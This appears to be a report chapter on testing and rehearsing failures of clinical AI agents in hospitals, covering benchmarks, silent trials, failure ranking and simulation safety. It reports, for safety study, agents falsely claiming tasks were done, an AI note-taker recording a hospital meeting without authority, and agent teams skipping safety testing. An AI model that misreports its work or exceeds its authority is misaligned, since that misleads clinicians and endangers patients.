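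Results from models this small don't show what the rates would be in a commercial product, and Bellibatlu and colleagues found no task that an agent passed on every run while changing what it ordered. The method is still worth copying, because a hospital preparing a rehearsal needs to know whether its agent tends to repeat one mistake or make a new one each time, and running the same task five times takes little effort.

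The original benchmark never sends orders to the record server, because resetting the server for every task would take too long. Its software checks only that an order is readable as data, then reports success to the agent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent one referral order to two addresses on the same server, the server accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. The benchmark would have reported success for both, whereas a real rejection would have given the agent a chance to correct itself.

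Scoring only the end of a task leaves out how the agent got there. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, an article in *PLOS Medicine*, propose scoring the whole sequence of actions on three counts:

- whether each action makes clinical sense at that point
- whether the agent avoids unsafe steps, such as recommending a treatment without checking for contraindications
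- whether it avoids unnecessary tests, referrals and costs

The article gives the example of a patient who arrives in an emergency department with abdominal pain. The history should guide the blood tests, and the blood tests should guide the imaging. An agent that orders everything at once may still reach the right diagnosis, but its work is not equivalent to choosing each test based on earlier findings. Because good clinicians take different routes, the article recommends that expert panels define a range of acceptable practice instead of one correct path. It acknowledges that such benchmarks will be expensive and warns that agents could learn to raise their scores without becoming more useful.

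Even small-scale scoring of this kind would help a hospital. Suppose a discharge agent produces a correct medication list without opening the allergy record. The list looks fine, and the fault will matter only when a patient has an allergy.

A test on a simulated record leaves out the people on a ward, who may misread the agent's order or change the plan halfway through. A public benchmark also leaves out the hospital's own alerts, order menus and inboxes.

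### Simulated patients and simulated hospitals

An agent that talks to patients needs to be tested in conversation with someone who replies. Ufonia, a British company, makes Dora, an AI agent that phones patients before and after operations. AI Engineer's *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026), an account of a talk by Ufonia engineer Jared Joselowitz, reports that Dora has made about 200,000 clinical calls across 20 UK hospitals.

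Ufonia's test system, MATRIX, has a language model play the patient. A scenario tells the simulated patient what to do in a conversation with Dora, such as asking whether Dora is human. A second model reads the transcript and checks it for hazards that the company listed with clinicians, such as missing a sudden loss of vision after eye surgery, inventing a medical answer or ignoring a patient's distress. The company tested an early version of this automated judge on 240 synthetic transcripts, 160 of them deliberately hazardous, and it missed almost none of the hazards. Joselowitz described it as at least as good as the ten clinicians who judged the same material. When Dora fails a scenario, the engineers revise its data or instructions and run the tests again.

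Joselowitz's case for simulation starts from the limits of learning on patients. A company can't deliberately give some patients a worse version of the agent to see what happens, and it can't take back advice after a phone call. Rare dangers, such as sudden loss of vision, may also never arise in a small pilot, but engineers can simulate them as often as they want.

If an agent gets through 3,000 independent simulated calls of one kind without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate in such calls is below about 1 in 1,000. No ward could stage the 3,000 live sessions needed to show the same thing in a rehearsal.

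That estimate holds only for calls like the simulated ones, and simulated patients may not behave like real ones. Ufonia showed people real and simulated conversations side by side and asked them to pick out the real patient. Joselowitz reported that in three of four sets, most found the simulated patient more realistic. This is good evidence that the transcripts are convincing. But people who find a simulated patient more realistic than an actual one may be relying on their idea of how patients talk, and real patients may be odder than that. They hand the phone to a daughter, misremember their tablets or agree to everything to end the call.

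Some simulators leave out difficult behaviour on purpose. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that help patients with tasks, most of the simulated patients are cooperative so that the test establishes basic competence first. The simulated patients also carry on when a suggestion is only partly helpful, where a real caller might hang up. Automated judges also need checking. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a safety test for mental health chatbots, reports that an earlier version of its judge was more lenient than clinicians.

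Staff are probably harder to simulate than patients. Whether a pharmacist questions an agent's order may depend on how many orders are waiting, how the screen labels this one and whether the last ten were right. A language model can play a pharmacist who asks sensible questions, but its behaviour doesn't indicate how often a particular pharmacist would ask no questions late in a shift. *PhysicianBench* lists tests with simulated physicians only as a future extension.

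Joselowitz calls simulation necessary but insufficient. Ufonia follows it with user tests, then evaluation with real patients under clinicians' supervision, then monitored use in which the agent gains independence as evidence accumulates. He also described a hazard specific to speech, which text-only tests can miss. If a patient interrupts Dora halfway through a safety instruction, a weaker model answers the new question and never returns to the instruction.

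A conversation with one patient also leaves out the competition for beds, scanners and staff. In *A Clinical Environment Simulator for Dynamic AI Evaluation*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a virtual hospital in which a "hospital engine" tracks beds, staff workload and equipment, and a linked "patient engine" simulates how each patient's disease progresses and responds to the AI's decisions. A patient may deteriorate if the AI delays a test, but ordering every available test for one patient may make others wait. Luo and colleagues would also subject the AI to simultaneous emergencies and system failures, and score it on hospital operations as well as patients' outcomes.

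In June, HLTH's *SNUH and Harvard Launch First Virtual Hospital for Medical AI Validation* (2026) presented the simulator from Seoul National University Hospital and Harvard Medical School as already launched. The paper more tentatively describes what the simulator "would" do. A hospital should find out what it could run before planning around the simulator.

The idea suits agents that manage beds or discharges, whose mistakes can affect patients the agents never dealt with. A ward exercise could hardly stage a week of delayed discharges. But testers can't tell from how busy the staff are whether a nurse believes what the agent has written.

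### Silent trials

A silent trial, also called shadow mode, runs the AI system on the hospital's live data. A sepsis model, for example, might calculate every patient's risk each hour for three months without showing it to anyone. Researchers then compare its warnings with what happened to the patients. The trial tests the system on real data feeds, with their late results, missing fields and local abbreviations, and measures its accuracy on the hospital's own patients. It can also show how often the system crashes or uses out-of-date information.

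The CANAIRI group, a collaboration on trials of AI in healthcare, argues that silent trials should be mandatory. There is a good practical reason for this, because performance can change when a system is used with a different mix of patients, different ways of recording data and different working habits (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*). A silent trial can reveal the effects of at least the first two before any clinician acts on the output. It still uses patients' records, so it needs ethical review.

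A rule would have to define a silent trial, and practice varies. El Arab and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development and describe the evidence from this intermediate phase as "conceptually unsettled". Tikhomirov and colleagues' scoping review in *Nature Health* (2026) examined 75 studies of silent trials. Most concentrated on technical metrics, and there was little on human factors.

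Part of that gap is inherent in the method, because staff who can't see the output can't misread it, ignore it or trust it too much. Researchers can show clinicians the output afterwards and ask whether it makes sense, but clinicians reviewing old cases in an office work under different conditions from those on the ward. Most of what is known about how clinicians respond to wrong AI output comes from separate experiments.

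### Why blocking an agent's actions changes the test

Hiding a sepsis model's warnings makes little difference to what the model does next, because it reads the next set of vital signs and calculates again. An agent's next step, however, depends on the result of its last one. To keep a trial silent, the hospital has to block the agent's orders and messages, so the agent never has to respond to the effects of its own actions.

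The organisers also have to choose what the agent sees when they block an order. If they return an error, the agent may try again or give up, which it would not have done in live use. If they return a success message, as MedAgentBench does, the agent carries on as though the order had been placed.

Suppose an agent has to prepare the discharge of a 74-year-old woman with heart failure. In the silent run, the ward team prepares the same discharge in the usual way.

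| Step | Live run | Silent run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads the chart at 9 a.m. | It finds a kidney function result from Monday. | It finds the same result. |
| 2. It orders a new blood test. | A nurse takes blood, and by 11 a.m. the result shows that the kidneys have got worse. | The software blocks the order and reports success. No blood reaches the laboratory. |
| 3. It prepares the prescriptions. | It lowers one dose to suit the new result. | It waits for a result that never comes, or uses Monday's and keeps the higher dose. |
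| 4. It sends the list to the pharmacy. | A pharmacist replies that two of the drugs duplicate each other, and the agent removes one. | The message goes nowhere, and both drugs stay on the list. |
| 5. It messages the patient's daughter about transport. | She can't come until Thursday, so the agent asks the ward to change the plan. | The daughter never gets the message, and the plan still says Wednesday. |

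The two runs diverge at the second step, and the later differences arise because the silent run blocks the agent's orders and messages. A reviewer scoring the silent run would find a dose that is too high, a duplicated drug and a wrong discharge date. In the live run, the new blood result led the agent to lower the dose, the pharmacist caught the duplicate, and the daughter's reply corrected the date. But the live agent could also have made mistakes that were impossible in the silent run, such as removing the wrong one of the two drugs after the pharmacist replied. The silent trial's error rate may therefore be too high or too low, and the trial alone can't show which.

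The ward team's own work distorts the result further. If the doctor orders her own kidney test that morning, the agent may use the result from the chart, which makes step 2 look like a success. By the afternoon, the agent may be largely copying the doctor's finished medication list, which wouldn't exist in live use because the doctor would have left it to the agent.

Organisers can reduce these problems by giving the agent a private copy of the chart in which its own orders appear, though the copy won't produce a blood result or a reply from the pharmacy. Someone could play the pharmacist, but that raises the earlier doubts about simulated staff. Organisers can also stop each run at the first blocked action, score it, and start again from the real chart. This gives a fair measure of single decisions, but it doesn't show how an early mistake affects later steps, which is a large part of what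 makes agents risky. In a rehearsal, the agent could instead act on a test patient (a fictitious record in the real clinical software), and the ward's own staff could respond.

### When an agent is ready for a ward's time

There is little precedent for going through these tests in sequence. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies published up to February 2025. Of the 20 that contributed evidence on real-world evaluation, one used simulation, eight included live or prospective evaluation and seven relied only on past data. Simulation has clearly not been a routine step in this literature, although some hospitals may have run simulations without publishing them. The systems studied also mostly supported decisions and did not act as agents.

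Hospitals will therefore have to set their own entry conditions. No single pass mark would suit every agent, since a wrong dose of blood thinner is more serious than a wrong appointment time. Hospitals should not wait for an agent that makes no errors before rehearsing. Organisers can inject failures, and staff may be least prepared for the mistakes of an agent that is nearly always right. The six conditions below are inferences from the evidence above, and no published standard sets them.

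1. **The hospital has fixed the version.** It records the model, instructions, tools and permissions, and repeats the relevant tests if any of them changes.
2. **The agent can do the ward's routine tasks in a test copy of the hospital's own record system.** The copy should carry out valid orders and refuse invalid ones, as the live system would. Testers run each task at least five times, compare the orders as well as the scores, and check that every order mentioned in a note exists. If any run produces an order that could seriously harm a patient, the agent goes back for repair.
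3. **The agent stops or asks for help when it should.** Testers give it two patients with similar names, a missing result and a chart that contradicts itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review that covers agents, argues that what matters most is whether an agent fails in a way that people can detect and recover from.
4. **An agent that talks to patients has been through simulated conversations that include difficult ones.** The simulated patients should interrupt, give half-answers and hang up, and clinicians should check a sample of the automated judge's verdicts, including the passes.
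5. **A silent trial on the same ward has produced a count of each type of error.** It should cover nights and weekends, and the report should mark the point in each run where the agent first tried to act. Kameron Black, one of MedAgentBench's developers, says in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) that people need to know how often agents make errors, and of what type, before using them.
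6. **The controls work at a desk.** Someone has switched the agent off and confirmed that it stopped, traced one of its actions through the log, and sent a request for help that reached a named person. The rehearsal can then test whether a night nurse with three other things to do can manage the same.

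## Choosing which agent failures to rehearse

An agent that has passed bench tests and a silent trial can still fail in far more ways than a ward has time to rehearse. A hospital might manage only a handful of scenarios before launch. Organisers can choose them by mapping what the agent does, listing how each step could go wrong and ranking the possible failures. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, found that most of the evidence on medical agents still comes from benchmarks, simulations and past data.

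### Mapping the agent's workflow

The map needs one row for each step, with the step's data source, the agent's write access and the person expected to check the result. This is a map for an invented discharge agent:

| Step | Data source | Write access | Person expected to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the chart and proposes patients for discharge | Notes, results, vital signs | None | Ward doctor |
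| Prepares the medication list | Home medication list, ward drug chart | Drafts orders that wait for a signature | Ward doctor, then pharmacist |
| Books a follow-up blood test | Clinic scheduling system | Books directly | Nobody |
| Sends instructions to the patient or a relative | Contact details, discharge letter | Sends directly | Discharge nurse, on weekdays |
| Marks the discharge as ready | Its own task log | Changes the bed's status | Bed manager |

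The third column should record what the software permits, which may be more than the project team intended. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hospital can limit a tool by making it read-only, restricting it to one patient or holding its actions until a human approves them.

Organisers should fill in the last column by asking the people named in it, including those who work nights. A pharmacist may say that she checks doses but assumes the doctor has checked whether any drug is missing. In the invented map, nobody checks whether the agent actually booked the blood test, and nobody checks the instructions to patients at weekends. Either gap could be rehearsed as a scenario, though the hospital might do better to assign someone to check the booking straight away.

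### Nine kinds of failure

The nine kinds of failure below overlap. For example, an agent that uses an old result may also take a plausible wrong action. The list still helps a team avoid rehearsing several versions of the same mistake.

| Failure | Example on a ward | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or stale data | The agent sets a dose from Monday's kidney result after a worse one has arrived | Tests of medical agents |
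| Wrong patient | It records an allergy in the chart of another patient with the same name | Mainly inferred from retail agents |
| Omission | It leaves a blood thinner off the discharge list | Tests of medical agents |
| Wrong action that looks plausible | It starts a standard treatment that is unsafe for this patient | Tests on medical records |
| Exceeding its authority | It joins and records a clinical meeting without permission | One real incident |
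| False report of completion | It tells a clinic that it has corrected an allergy after the system refused the change | Tests of medical agents |
| Silent stoppage | It stops overnight with six discharges half prepared and alerts nobody | Mainly inferred from other automation |
| Conflict between agents | One agent books transport for noon while another holds back the patient's medicines | Inferred from agents that build software |
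| Outage once staff rely on it | It goes down after the ward has stopped keeping its own discharge list | Inferred from failures of record systems |

Health records are often out of date, as Pugh (2026) notes in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, while patients' own accounts are more current but depend on memory. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with bad information by introducing faults into the tools that small open models used for clinical tasks. Some tools returned old or incomplete results, and others returned another patient's data or an error. The models failed in 32% to 68% of the runs with a fault, depending on the model, counting only tasks that the same model had solved without one.

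Stronger models also struggle in messy conditions. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) tested agents in a simulated emergency department with delayed laboratory results and incomplete records. Claude Opus 4.6 broke at least one safety-critical requirement in 27.5% of runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 34.0%. Both models now have successors, and the test did not isolate the effect of delayed results.

When an agent misreports a value, a later check may not catch it. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, created 416 faulty runs by planting single errors in correct runs of clinical tasks, then had six AI models judge them. A majority of the models flagged every dose that was wrong by a factor of ten, but only 35% of the runs in which the agent misreported a value from the record. In nine of 40 sampled verdicts that passed a run as safe, the model noted the discrepancy but passed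 the run anyway. Staff may do better or worse than these models, which is a good reason to include a misreported value in a rehearsal.

The clearest evidence on wrong-patient errors comes from retail. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes agents that looked up a customer when two records matched. When the lookup showed only one match, many agents wrote to that record, and some changed the wrong customer's account. The errors became less common when the lookup showed every match. A hospital could recreate this hazard with two test patients who share a name but have different dates of birth.

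Omissions may be the most important errors to rehearse, because they leave nothing on the screen for anyone to question. When Liu and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on PhysicianBench, the set of longer clinical tasks, they found few wrong conclusions. More often, the agent was broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Automatic scoring can miss omissions too. Ghafouri deleted a required laboratory check from 38 runs, and MedAgentBench's grader passed all of them.

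A wrong action can also look sensible to someone who doesn't know the patient. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) analysed 178 failures by a language model that reviewed patients' medicines. Only 14% were factual errors, and in the other 86% the model had misjudged the context, for example by acting too soon or by applying a protocol without adjusting it to the patient. *RealICU* (2026) similarly found, in tests on intensive care records, that agents tended to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the full package of treatment before ruling out reasons to withhold it. A scenario built on such an error should use a treatment that would be right for most patients on the ward.

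In one familiar kind of false completion report, an agent mentions an order in a note but never places it. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a more complex case. A patient had a growing lung nodule, and the latest report recommended a biopsy. The record also contained a note that someone had communicated findings by telephone, but those findings were from a different scan. The agent tried twice to record the nodule's follow-up as completed, and automated checks blocked both attempts.

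Outside medicine, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how often failing agents claim success. On a set of everyday tasks in personal apps, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly reported finishing. AI judges tended to treat the confident wording of the final message as evidence of success, and a tired doctor might do the same.

An agent can also repeat an action because it did not detect that the first attempt succeeded. Zhan and colleagues made the record system save an entry and then return a timeout error. When the software simply retried after such errors, one model created duplicates in 51 of 60 runs. On a ward, a duplicate could be a second order for the same drug.

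Evidence on silent stoppage is thinner. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024), which analyses a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018, uses the term "invisible automation" for weaknesses in how an organisation keeps people aware of what an automated system is doing. The nearest medical example is an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues added a software layer to guard against faulty data. The layer replaced detailed error messages with a generic one, and the model Qwen3.5-9B kept sending invalid requests and failed to make required entries. Its successes fell from 481 to 297 in 732 runs, although its unsafe changes to the record fell from 12 to none. A hospital that counted only harmful actions would have called this an improvement, even though the model failed to place orders that patients needed.

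### The note-taker that joined hepatology rounds

The clearest real case of an agent acting without authority happened in Ontario, where an Otter transcription agent recorded a hospital meeting. The fullest account is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital that recounts what the hospital had reported.

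A doctor left the hospital in June 2023, but the organiser of the liver specialists' rounds never removed him from the invitation. He had also used his personal email address for the meeting, against hospital policy, so the invitation stayed in his calendar. In September 2024 he installed Otter on a personal device, and on 23 September it used the link in his calendar to join the rounds and recorded the discussion without notice. The hospital found out when Otter emailed the participants a summary and access to the transcript, which included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment.

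Containing the breach was also difficult. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the doctor to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he did not reply. The Information and Privacy Commissioner concluded that the hospital should have asked Otter directly. The letter also recommended checking that people lose access when they leave the hospital, and requiring the host to admit each participant from a virtual lobby.

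The hospital had never approved Otter. The letter calls it a transcription tool, while Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, treats it as an AI agent that attended in the doctor's place.

Hospitals could rehearse this failure with few resources. An unfamiliar AI note-taker joins a meeting about a fictitious patient, and observers record whether anyone notices it, who removes it and whether the discussion stops until it is gone. After the breach, the hospital told staff to check the participant list and remove unapproved tools before discussing patients. A rehearsal would show whether they do so when the meeting is running late. A similar rehearsal for an approved agent might have it cancel an order that only a doctor may cancel.

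### When several agents share the work

Hospitals may soon run several agents on one patient's discharge, and a team of agents can be less careful than one agent alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents use synthetic patient records to build software for deciding which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents could not meet both of their goals, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

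In each run, either one agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight programming agents that ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and small for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a hospital can't infer from one task how a team of agents will behave on another.

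Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, discover that it would harm patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but explained the gap on the news task less clearly. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements.

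All of these agents had the same goals, so the experiment provides little evidence about open conflict. It does suggest a scenario in which every agent completes its own task but the discharge still goes wrong. A medication agent might prepare a new injection while a transport agent books the ride home, and neither arranges for anyone to teach the patient to inject. In the rehearsal, observers would ask staff who is responsible for the whole discharge. If three staff members each name someone else, the hospital has found a latent safety threat before any agent has made a mistake.

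### Outages and precedents from other drills

Hospitals already practise for the loss of the electronic record. In a downtime drill, staff switch to paper orders, printed medication charts and telephone calls, then enter the backlog when the system returns. Emergency doctors have also taken part in simulations in which a hacked medical device, such as a pump or defibrillator, makes the simulated patient ill. *Detecting the Failures Nobody Sees* cites six in situ simulations of emergencies during robot-assisted chest surgery, which identified 28 latent safety threats, nine of them high priority.

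An agent that has stopped altogether calls for a downtime drill, which tests whether a manual fallback works when, usually, everyone knows that the system is down. If the agent is running but wrong, the rehearsal should follow a device simulation, in which the team may see only a deteriorating patient and has to consider that the equipment is responsible.

An outage is more dangerous months after the agent's launch than on its first day, when staff still remember how to do the work themselves. A rehearsal before launch can't fully reproduce the later outage, so the hospital should schedule another a few months into use. By then, the ward may have stopped keeping its own list of discharges, or new nurses may never have prepared one.

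Agents may also return work to staff when staff are least able to take it on. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) gave two models simulated healthcare tasks, including discharge, and worsened the conditions in three stages, each adding a technical fault, a problem with the person being served and an operational strain such as short staffing. The models only described what they would do. Of the 120 plans at each stage, 10 relied on human help at the first, 111 at the second and all 120 at the third, where 88 left the core of the task to a person. An outage scenario should therefore take place on a busy simulated shift, because a quiet one would make the fallback look better than it is.

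### Ranking the failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a process can fail and ranking them by severity and likelihood. A group that includes people who do the work goes through the process map and asks what could go wrong at each step, why, and what would happen to the patient. The group scores each failure, multiplies the scores, and deals with the highest products first. Many versions add a detectability score, which is higher when people are less likely to catch the failure in time.

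Simulation programmes can use an FMEA to choose scenarios, and use what happens in a simulation to complete the FMEA. Colman, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *Prevent Safety Threats in New Construction through Integration of Simulation and FMEA*, combined the two methods to find hazards in new hospital buildings. *Detecting the Failures Nobody Sees* cites a comparison by Nielsen and colleagues in which watching simulated scenarios revealed more possible failures than brainstorming did. Organisers should therefore revise their initial list of possible failures after each session.

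Each score needs a written definition. Ghafouri used four severity levels, from no plausible effect on the patient to permanent harm or death, based on an established index of medication errors. A dose ten times too high was in the top level, and a dose ten times too low was one level below. To score likelihood, a hospital can use the error counts from its silent trial, although blocking the agent's actions may have distorted those counts.

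The table below is an invented example for the discharge agent. Severity and likelihood run from 1 to 5. Detectability runs from 1 (staff would almost certainly catch the failure) to 5 (staff would almost certainly miss it).

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood | Detectability | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a blood thinner | 5 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
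| Sets a dose from an old kidney result | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Reports a blood test as booked when it is not | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| Stops halfway without an alert | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Sends instructions to the wrong patient | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 |

If the group ranked the failures by severity and likelihood alone, it would rehearse the missing blood thinner and the old kidney result. When the group also considers detectability, the false booking rises from third place to first because nobody checks the booking, and the missing blood thinner falls from first to third because the group expects the pharmacist to notice the omission.

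The standard objection is that these scores are ordinal, meaning that they put failures in order without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the group decided that each step up the severity scale doubles the harm, and relabelled the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The order of severity would stay the same, but the new labels alone would put the blood thinner first again. The products of all three scores would be 96 for the blood thinner, 72 for the kidney result, 60 for the false booking, 48 for the wrong patient and 16 for the stoppage.

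Detectability is also hard to use when choosing what to rehearse, because the score is a guess about what the rehearsal is meant to measure. The blood thinner scores 2 only because the group trusts the pharmacist to compare the old list with the new one. If she doesn't, the score might be 4, and the product would be 60, moving the failure to the top of the original ranking. When a low detectability score depends on one busy person, that is a reason to rehearse the failure rather than drop it.

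The products can still help a group discuss and shortlist the failures. The final choice should also depend on whether a simpler safeguard would be enough. In the invented example, software could compare the dates of the kidney results and block any dose based on an old one. That leaves the missing blood thinner and the false booking to rehearse on the ward. The blood thinner scenario would test a check that the hospital relies on, and the booking scenario would test whether anyone notices a problem that nobody is assigned to find. Sending instructions to the wrong patient is too severe to ignore despite its low product, but the hospital can test it thoroughly at a desk.

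### Producing the chosen failure

Organisers can replay a recorded error, script the agent's output, corrupt its input, or let the live agent run and wait for a mistake. In every case, they have to confine the agent's actions to the test patient.

A replay uses an error the agent made in the silent trial, transferred to a fictitious chart. The mistake is real, and every shift can face the same one, so organisers can compare how often each shift catches it. Ghafouri used a similar method, copying a correct run and changing one thing, such as deleting an order but keeping the final message that it had been placed. But a replay can't answer questions, so if a nurse asks the agent why the blood thinner is missing, the scenario may break down just as she is about to catch the error.

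A member of the simulation team can write the agent's replies to staff, following a script that sets out what the agent treats as true and how it responds to a challenge. The team can then stage a rare failure and adapt it as the case unfolds. This misleads staff about who is writing the messages, so it needs ethical review. The operator may reveal the deception by typing slowly, or may back down more readily than the real agent would. Operators will also respond differently from one another unless they have practised together.

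Corrupting the input leaves the agent to make its own mistake, so its explanation and replies to staff would be authentic. In the radiology case, organisers could put a genuine-looking note about one scan in the record of a patient who needs follow-up for a different scan. But the agent may not make the mistake. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the small models still completed about a third to two-thirds of the tasks despite a fault, and a stronger agent might complete more. Organisers should try the corrupted chart at least five times at a desk and keep a recording of a failed run in case the agent gets it right on the day. They may also need the vendor's help to simulate a timeout or a lost message, because current agent software rarely lets testers inject such faults, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*.

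Letting the live agent run is the most realistic method but the least efficient, because genuine errors may be too rare to appear in a whole series of sessions, and the organisers may be unable to repeat one that does. Huo and colleagues note that developers struggle to tell whether an error they can't repeat came from a real defect, chance or a temporary condition in the environment. The method's great advantage is that it can reveal a failure nobody had thought of.

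Scripts can rehearse only the failures their writers imagined. A replay can include only errors that someone recognised in the silent trial, and a corrupted chart can include only hazards that someone thought to plant. A group planning for hepatology rounds in 2024 probably would not have listed a former colleague's calendar as a hazard.

A sensible programme would use replays for the failures organisers want to count, since each shift needs to face the same error. It would use a hidden operator when staff have to question the agent, and corrupted charts when the agent's own response matters. In every session, the live agent should also handle some routine work on the test patient while observers record anything odd. Organisers could ask someone outside the project, such as a night nurse or a pharmacist from another ward, to choose one scenario without seeing the ranked list.

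## Setting up the simulated patient and protecting real ones

In situ simulation uses staff, space and equipment that real patients may need at any moment, and it can bring imitation drugs and modified devices into working wards. A rehearsal with an AI agent carries the same risks. The agent also has access to the hospital's systems, so its orders and messages about the simulated patient can reach departments that don't know about the exercise.

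### Hazards of ordinary simulations

Little has been published on these hazards. In *Health and safety considerations for healthcare simulation*, O'Dea, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) found 16 articles on the physical risks of simulation. Seven dealt with simulation supplies getting into clinical areas, and six with interference with real care or misuse of the hospital's resources.

Simulations can easily set off real emergency calls. Brazil, Scott and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a simulation safety policy for translational simulation programs in healthcare*, describe a service on Australia's Gold Coast that ran 344 hours of simulation in clinical areas in 2020. Most of its near misses were emergency calls that clinicians triggered by accident while absorbed in a scenario. In another near miss, security officers forcibly restrained an actor playing a disturbed patient because they didn't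 know it was an exercise.

In *Simulation safety first*, Raemer, Hannenberg and Mullen (2018) describe a simulation in which nobody noticed one participant phoning the hospital's switchboard about a cardiac arrest. The caller gave a made-up room in a different building, and the confusion took hours to sort out. The opposite mistake also happens. When an obstetrician who directed a simulation centre called a colleague to help with two real emergencies, the colleague came reluctantly because she assumed it was a simulation. These anecdotes don't show how often such mistakes happen, but an agent that pages staff could cause either one.

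Simulation supplies can also end up in real patient care. The Gold Coast organisers think a simulated painkiller is most likely to reach a real patient just after a session, when it is lying on a bench and the participants have left for the debrief. The risk is higher if everyone has to clear the bay quickly for a real emergency.

The best-documented harm from simulation supplies came through ordinary purchasing, not an in situ session. In December 2014, New York's health department learned that an urgent care clinic had given two patients a non-sterile salt solution made for practising on manikins. Both developed a fever during the infusion and went to hospital, and one developed sepsis. *Adverse Events Associated with Administration of Simulation Intravenous Fluids to Patients*, the official US account by Robyn, Hunter and colleagues, reports that 43 clinical facilities in 23 states bought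 the product between May 2014 and January 2015, and that ten of these may have given it to 45 patients. By 9 February 2015, there were reports of adverse events in 25 people, 11 of whom went to hospital. Two patients who received the fluid died, though it is not known whether the fluid contributed.

None of the facilities realised they were buying a training product. The bag looked much like a normal one, and the phrase identifying it as a simulation product was in letters less than two millimetres high. Two New York clinics had tried to order their regular saline, received an electronic alert that it was unavailable, and had to choose an alternative. The ordering and delivery systems handled the imitation fluid like any other product, and they could handle a fictitious order from an agent the same way.

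Labels help, but it is safer to use imitations that can't cause harm. *A Guide for Medical Educators* describes an emergency department that used real drugs from its resuscitation cart and, for everything else, empty syringes and vials that were never filled with water or air. Someone who walks off with an empty syringe can't inject a patient with the wrong fluid. Such built-in protection is uncommon. In the review by O'Dea and colleagues, 15 of the 16 articles recommended rules, training or similar measures, which depend on people following them, and only three recommended engineering controls such as safer equipment or better room design. Hospitals can build in more protection with an agent, because they can block its access to every real patient's record.

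### Whether real patients suffer

There is no good evidence on whether in situ simulation harms patients being treated nearby. Truchot, Boucher and colleagues (2022) reviewed 81 emergency medicine studies in *Is in situ simulation in emergency medicine safe?* Only 33 assessed safety, most of them by looking for latent threats to future patients. Nine described how often sessions were cancelled. Two considered the effect on patients in the department at the time, but neither measured those patients' outcomes. In one of these, 4 of the 118 participants who completed a questionnaire reported disruption or another negative effect.

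None of the 81 studies measured waiting times or counted patients who left without being seen. The studies reported no accidents, but none of them checked the hospital's official accident reports.

The same research group later measured waits and early departures in its Quebec trial of announced and unannounced sessions. The wait for ambulatory patients rose from 1.6 hours in the six hours before an announced session to 2.7 hours in the six hours after it. An average of 8.4 patients left without being seen after unannounced sessions, compared with 4.3 after announced ones. Truchot and colleagues still concluded that both kinds of session were safe.

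The figures don't establish that, but they don't establish harm either. Twelve of the 13 announced sessions began between 6:45 and 8 a.m., so the comparison is mostly between the end of the night and the morning, when emergency departments tend to fill up. The unannounced sessions began between 9:30 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., which may be why more patients gave up waiting. The researchers found no effect of session time on length of stay, but 18 sessions are too few to rule one out.

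In their 2022 review, Truchot and colleagues suggest treating the safety of current patients as a "balancing measure", a quality-improvement term for something people track in case a change causes trouble elsewhere. For a discharge agent, good measures would be how long real orders wait for a pharmacist and how late real patients go home. A hospital could get a fairer comparison by using the same hours on days without a rehearsal.

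### Deciding when to cancel

Many programmes agree on no-go criteria beforehand, as the New York cardiac arrest programme did. Published lists, such as the one in *"No-Go Considerations" for In Situ Simulation Safety* (Bajaj, Minors and colleagues, 2018), rest on expert opinion because no one has tested which criteria prevent harm.

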